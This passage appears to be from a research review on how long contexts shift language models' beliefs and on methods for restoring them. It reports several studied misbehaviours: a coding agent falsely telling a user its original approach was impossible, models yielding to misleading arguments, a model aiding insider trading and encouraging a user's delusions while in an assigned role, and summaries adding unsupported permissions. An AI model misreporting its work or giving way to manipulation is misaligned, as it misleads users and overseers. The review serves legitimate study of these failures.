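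The test would need far fewer calls with a model that answers immediately and has public token probabilities. Each question would take one call per condition, or 600 calls for 100 questions in six conditions. With sampled answers, measuring a difference between two probabilities near 70% to within 5 percentage points takes about 650 answers per question in each condition. That comes to 390,000 calls, most of them with a long text in the context.

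Asking the model to state its probability takes less compute but is less precise. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found that models asked for a single estimate often gave one at or near 0% or 100%. If the first estimate is already 100%, a reminder cannot raise it further, so the estimate could not show an overshoot. Asking for five weighted estimates produced fewer extreme values in all 15 setups, but in most of them it also shrank the measured shifts. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) collects both stated confidence and token probabilities. Collecting both would be sensible here too, since a reminder may affect them differently.

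The questions should have original probabilities ranging from about 55% to 95%. Tsujimura and colleagues used multiple-choice questions designed so that any option is correct, so a model's problem-solving ability doesn't affect the results. The experimenter should also vary the order of the options and analyze each order separately. In one of Foster's games, Gemma 4 chose the first option in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first half the time, so the average across both orders looked like an even split between the actions.

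The experimenter would have to set a margin for restoration in advance, based on how much the probabilities vary when the question is reworded with no context. On questions where the context shifted the probabilities by more than this margin, the true reminder should bring them back to no more than the margin above or below their original values. Finding no significant difference from the original values would not be enough, because a small, noisy study could find none even if the reminder had failed.

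The margin also has to hold for individual questions across the whole range of starting probabilities. An answer that started at 55% should return to about 55%, and one that started at 95% should return to about 95%. If both end near 90%, the reminder has restored the answers but not their probabilities.

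## What else brings back the original answer, and when should it stay changed?

Sometimes the answer a model gives after a long context is better than its original one. If the model reads reliable studies showing that bans on single-use plastics increase total waste, it has a good reason to move from "support" to "oppose". Restoring "support" would discard what it has learned. A prior-belief reminder works against the shift whether or not the context contained good evidence, because its wording is the same in both cases.

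It is hard to judge how much a political book should change a model's beliefs. Puzzles avoid this problem because logic determines the right answer after every message.

### When to keep, update or ignore

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of such puzzles called BeliefTrack. In one task, the model starts with a list of possible rules for three numbers, such as "the sum is greater than 10". Each message then shows an example and whether it fits a hidden rule. In the other task, the model starts with a list of possible faults in an electrical circuit and receives instrument readings. In both tasks, the model must list every candidate that fits all the evidence so far after each message, and a program computes the correct list.

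The test counts three kinds of failure:

- **Failed stay:** the new evidence is redundant, so the correct list stays the same, but the model gives a wrong one.
- **Failed update:** a message corrects earlier evidence, and the model doesn't reach the new correct list.
- **Failed isolation:** irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority or time pressure, turns a correct list into a wrong one.

Reminding the model of its previous list could help after redundant evidence or irrelevant pressure, if that list was right. After a correction, the same reminder would point to an outdated answer.

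The table shows failure rates for Qwen3.5 9B, with the percentage for the rules task followed by the percentage for the circuit task.

| Failure | Original model | With a prompt | Trained on the same task | Trained on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed stay | 47.0 / 43.2 | 49.0 / 47.4 | 6.0 / 12.1 | 31.0 / 20.0 |
| Failed update | 60.0 / 62.7 | 69.0 / 63.5 | 8.0 / 15.9 | 34.0 / 21.4 |
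| Failed isolation | 83.7 / 95.4 | 81.4 / 81.4 | 18.6 / 16.3 | 41.9 / 34.9 |

The prompt instructed the model to track valid evidence, ignore everything else, and recheck every candidate after a correction. These instructions raised four of the six failure rates. They helped the older Qwen2.5 7B more, but it still failed in 48–95% of cases.

Reinforcement learning worked much better. The reward was the number of candidates on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them. A model that listed the only correct candidate and one wrong one got half the full reward. Isolation failures also fell sharply, even though the training included no irrelevant text. Scores on general knowledge and math tests barely changed.

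These failure rates look higher than a user would see in a single conversation, because a case counts as a failure if any of three attempts fails. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 47% would correspond to about 19% per attempt. The isolation percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 43 cases, which would make them imprecise. But larger models have the problem too. In a pilot test of 135 rule problems with irrelevant text, the error rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

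Without training, failures became more common when the decisive evidence was further back in the conversation. This suggests that a long context can make a model worse both at keeping a justified answer and at correcting an unjustified one. Choosing whether to keep or change an answer is easier in the puzzles than after reading a political book, because the puzzles clearly separate evidence from irrelevant text, while a book mixes facts with framing and rhetoric.

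### Resisting bad arguments and accepting corrections

A model that never changed its answer would resist misleading arguments but also reject valid corrections. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured both sides of this trade-off with a test called DuET-PD. They asked nine models multiple-choice questions about academic knowledge and safety. Over three messages, they then argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong.

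On the knowledge questions, GPT-4o abandoned 51.1% of its correct answers and accepted 85.3% of corrections. It therefore kept about 49% of its correct answers, but Tan and colleagues report 27.32% because they count all questions, including those it got wrong at the start. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 96.7% of its correct answers and accepted 98.7% of corrections, so it went along with almost any argument. On safety questions, GPT-4o was much harder to move, abandoning 12.5% of its correct answers and accepting only 26.3% of corrections.

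The researchers then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B. In one method, they prompted it to be cautious, weigh the evidence and accept correct information. In the others, they trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives the percentage for safety questions, then for knowledge questions.

| Version | Correct answers abandoned | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2 / 96.7 | 71.7 / 98.7 |
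| Cautious prompt | 81.1 / 94.8 | 87.3 / 98.6 |
| Trained only to resist | 0.7 / 6.6 | 1.2 / 14.4 |
| Trained to resist and accept | 14.0 / 73.5 | 70.3 / 89.4 |

Training the model only to resist nearly stopped it from changing its answers to safety questions. A very strong reminder could have the same effect, and a test that checked only whether the original answer returned would count this as a success. Tests of reminders should therefore include some contexts with valid corrections.

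Training on both kinds of reply worked well for safety questions but much less well for knowledge questions, where the model still abandoned almost three quarters of its correct answers. This may be because a model can often recognize the safe option from its wording, but has to know the subject to tell a good argument about physics or law from a bad one. The training also raised the model's initial accuracy on safety questions from 72.0% to 89.0%, which fits this explanation.

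### Asking in a fresh context

The simplest way to recover the original belief is to ask the question again with nothing else in the context. If the model, wording and settings are the same, this necessarily restores the original distribution over answers, including the 70% that a reminder leaves out. A single sampled answer may still differ from the first, and any original errors return too, as Tran found.

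The main drawback is that the model loses everything it learned from the context. How much this matters depends on the question. A survey question about plastics makes sense on its own, but a request to choose between suppliers described earlier does not. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36.4% of user messages in real multi-turn conversations were largely self-contained, but replies got substantially worse when they deleted the history before every message.

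A fresh context can also include the user's evidence without the model's earlier replies. Lin, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) with math problems split across several messages, where the model replied after each one. Qwen3 8B solved 90.2% of the problems when it got the original text in one message and 65.9% when the details arrived gradually. When the researchers combined the same pieces into one message without the model's replies, it solved 87.4%.

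Most of the lost accuracy therefore came back even though none of the user's information was removed. A reset-then-answer prompt raised accuracy to only 72.8%. Telling a model to start again seems a weak substitute for giving it a clean context.

### Trimming and summarizing the context

Software can remove or condense part of the history instead of starting again. Huang and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on real conversations and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping the full history, and in many cases keeping only the latest exchange did too. These shorter versions used about an eighth as much context.

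One reason may be that models reuse mistakes and assumptions from their earlier replies. A classifier found this in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies. In the cases from the three most common categories, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared every time. A model can't repeat an error from a reply that is no longer there, so some improvement was expected, but the result shows that the length of the context alone was not responsible.

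This kind of trimming would not help much in the plastics example, where a book supplied by the user causes the shift. Deleting the model's replies would leave the book in place and could remove the original "support" answer, which is already a kind of reminder. The software would have to remove the text that caused the shift, and Geng and colleagues could not reliably do that by deleting the most relevant sentences.

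Coding agents often run out of context, so they commonly use summaries. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex asks the model to summarize the conversation when it nears the context limit, then replaces the history with the summary. Codex warns users that repeated summarizing can make the model less accurate. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries tend to lose exact numbers and exceptions first. A summary is therefore more likely to record that the model supported the ban than that it gave "support" a probability of 70%. It could also be a poor reminder of the original answer, because the model writes it after reading the book.

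A summary can also lose the earlier decision. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in which an agent found a way to do exactly what the user wanted, but its software summarized the context before the agent had built anything. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that its original approach was impossible.

The researchers reran the session from just before that point. With the full context, the agent continued with its original approach in all 15 runs. They then compared three ways of condensing the context, with 35 runs each. Their own method kept all the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, and let the agent search the full history. With this method, the agent kept its original approach about twice as often as with a standard summary or another method that shortened the record.

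The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the standard method doesn't show to the model writing the summary. But the researchers' method still did better when they blocked access to that reasoning. They suggest that an agent can also infer an earlier decision from the text and actions that followed it. For a belief, this would mean keeping the answer, the original explanation and any choices based on it. The evidence comes mainly from one session, though, and concerns a plan rather than an opinion.

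Woolford and Suzuki also cite evidence that summaries can add permissions and restrictions that the history doesn't support. If a summary added an earlier answer that the model never gave in the same way, that answer would act like a planted one.

### Training for the same answer

Lin and colleagues used training to make a model's answer depend less on how the evidence arrives. They wanted the model to satisfy

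π(y | h) ≈ π(y | c)

where π(y | ·) is the model's distribution over answers, h is a conversation that reveals the facts gradually, and c is a single prompt containing the same facts. This goal differs from restoring p(y | x, ∅), because c includes the user's evidence. The model should change its answer when the user supplies a relevant fact, but not because it made a bad guess before that fact arrived.

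In canonical-context on-policy distillation, the model in training reads the conversation and writes a final answer. A frozen copy of the original model reads the complete prompt and calculates probabilities for each token of that answer. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. Training ignores the earlier replies because the model wrote them without all the facts.

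After training on about 6,000 math conversations, Qwen3 8B solved 82.5% of the problems it was given gradually, up from 65.9%. It still solved 90.2% of problems given all at once, so training closed about two thirds of the gap. Its average score on five other kinds of task rose from 36.9 to 49.8 when the information was given gradually. Math scores rose less in other models, by 7.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.7 for Qwen3 4B.

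The trained model was also much less affected by planted errors. When the researchers added a wrong solution as an earlier assistant reply, the original model's accuracy on complete problems fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model scored 89.3%. A model could achieve this by ignoring all its earlier replies, including useful ones. In one small check where the trained model needed information from an earlier assistant message, its accuracy stayed at 82.5%, but Lin and colleagues say more natural conversations remain untested.

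This training can't correct errors that the original model makes with the complete prompt. It also wouldn't remove the effect of a one-sided book. If the book counts as part of the user's evidence, it appears in both versions of the prompt, and the model learns to match an answer that the book has already shifted.

### Editing activations

Another approach leaves the text alone and changes the model's activations while it writes. *The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, tests a method called activation capping, which keeps a model from moving too far from its default assistant persona:

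h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the unit vector in the direction that represents the assistant persona, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along that direction, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 but leaves a position of 7 unchanged. A reminder that always added the same amount of support would have no such threshold.

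Lu and colleagues set the threshold close to the assistant's average position, so the method probably also changes many ordinary replies. They applied it to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The method reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% when prompts assigned the models harmful roles, without lowering overall performance on four standard tests. They chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

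They also replayed a conversation in which Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness, and its replies were more cautious with capping. But none of these experiments measured whether the probabilities of particular answers returned to their original values. Capping might restore an answer that changed because a long context gave the model a role, but there is less reason to expect it to help if the context worked as evidence.

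Ordinary requests can sometimes bring back the assistant persona without any editing. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading. As the user asked for practical explanations, Qwen's activations gradually returned to the normal assistant range. It had consistently answered earlier harmful questions, but it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns.

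Edits to activations may last longer than instructions. In *Model vs. User* (2026), researchers steered models toward values they did not favor by default. Models steered with system prompts often drifted back toward their default values during a conversation, while edits to activations generally held better.

But the same edit can have opposite effects in different contexts. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a steering direction on general factual questions, both with and without the opposite-day prompt, yet its effect still reversed after the chakra conversation. An edit meant to restore a belief could therefore strengthen the shift instead.

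Activation edits can also help a model update correctly. Xu and colleagues measured how BeliefTrack training changed a model's activations in cases that only the trained version got right, then added the average change to the untrained model. This reduced the three failure rates by 49–92% on the rules task and 13–24% on the circuit task. The method requires a trained version of the model, but it is meant to produce an answer that fits the evidence, whether or not that was the original answer.

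### Comparing the methods

Reminders take much less compute than training and require no access to a model's internals. In coding sessions, Ding and colleagues used an identity reminder of about 78 tokens, including a formatting example. It improved compliance with four strict formatting rules by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure and no identity reminder worked just as well.

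| Method | What goes in | What it can restore | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The earlier answer | Often the answer, but not reliably its probability | May restore an error or block a valid update |
| Fresh context | The question alone | The pre-context distribution | Loses everything learned from the context |
| Trimmed or summarized context | Selected or condensed history | Some of the original belief, if the cut removes what shifted it | May lose evidence or earlier decisions; summaries may add false claims |
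| Consistency training | Conversations paired with complete prompts | The answer the model gives when it sees the same evidence at once | Requires training; keeps errors made with the complete prompt |
| Activation methods | Edits to activations during a reply | The default persona; effect on original probabilities untested | Requires access to internals; effects can reverse between contexts |
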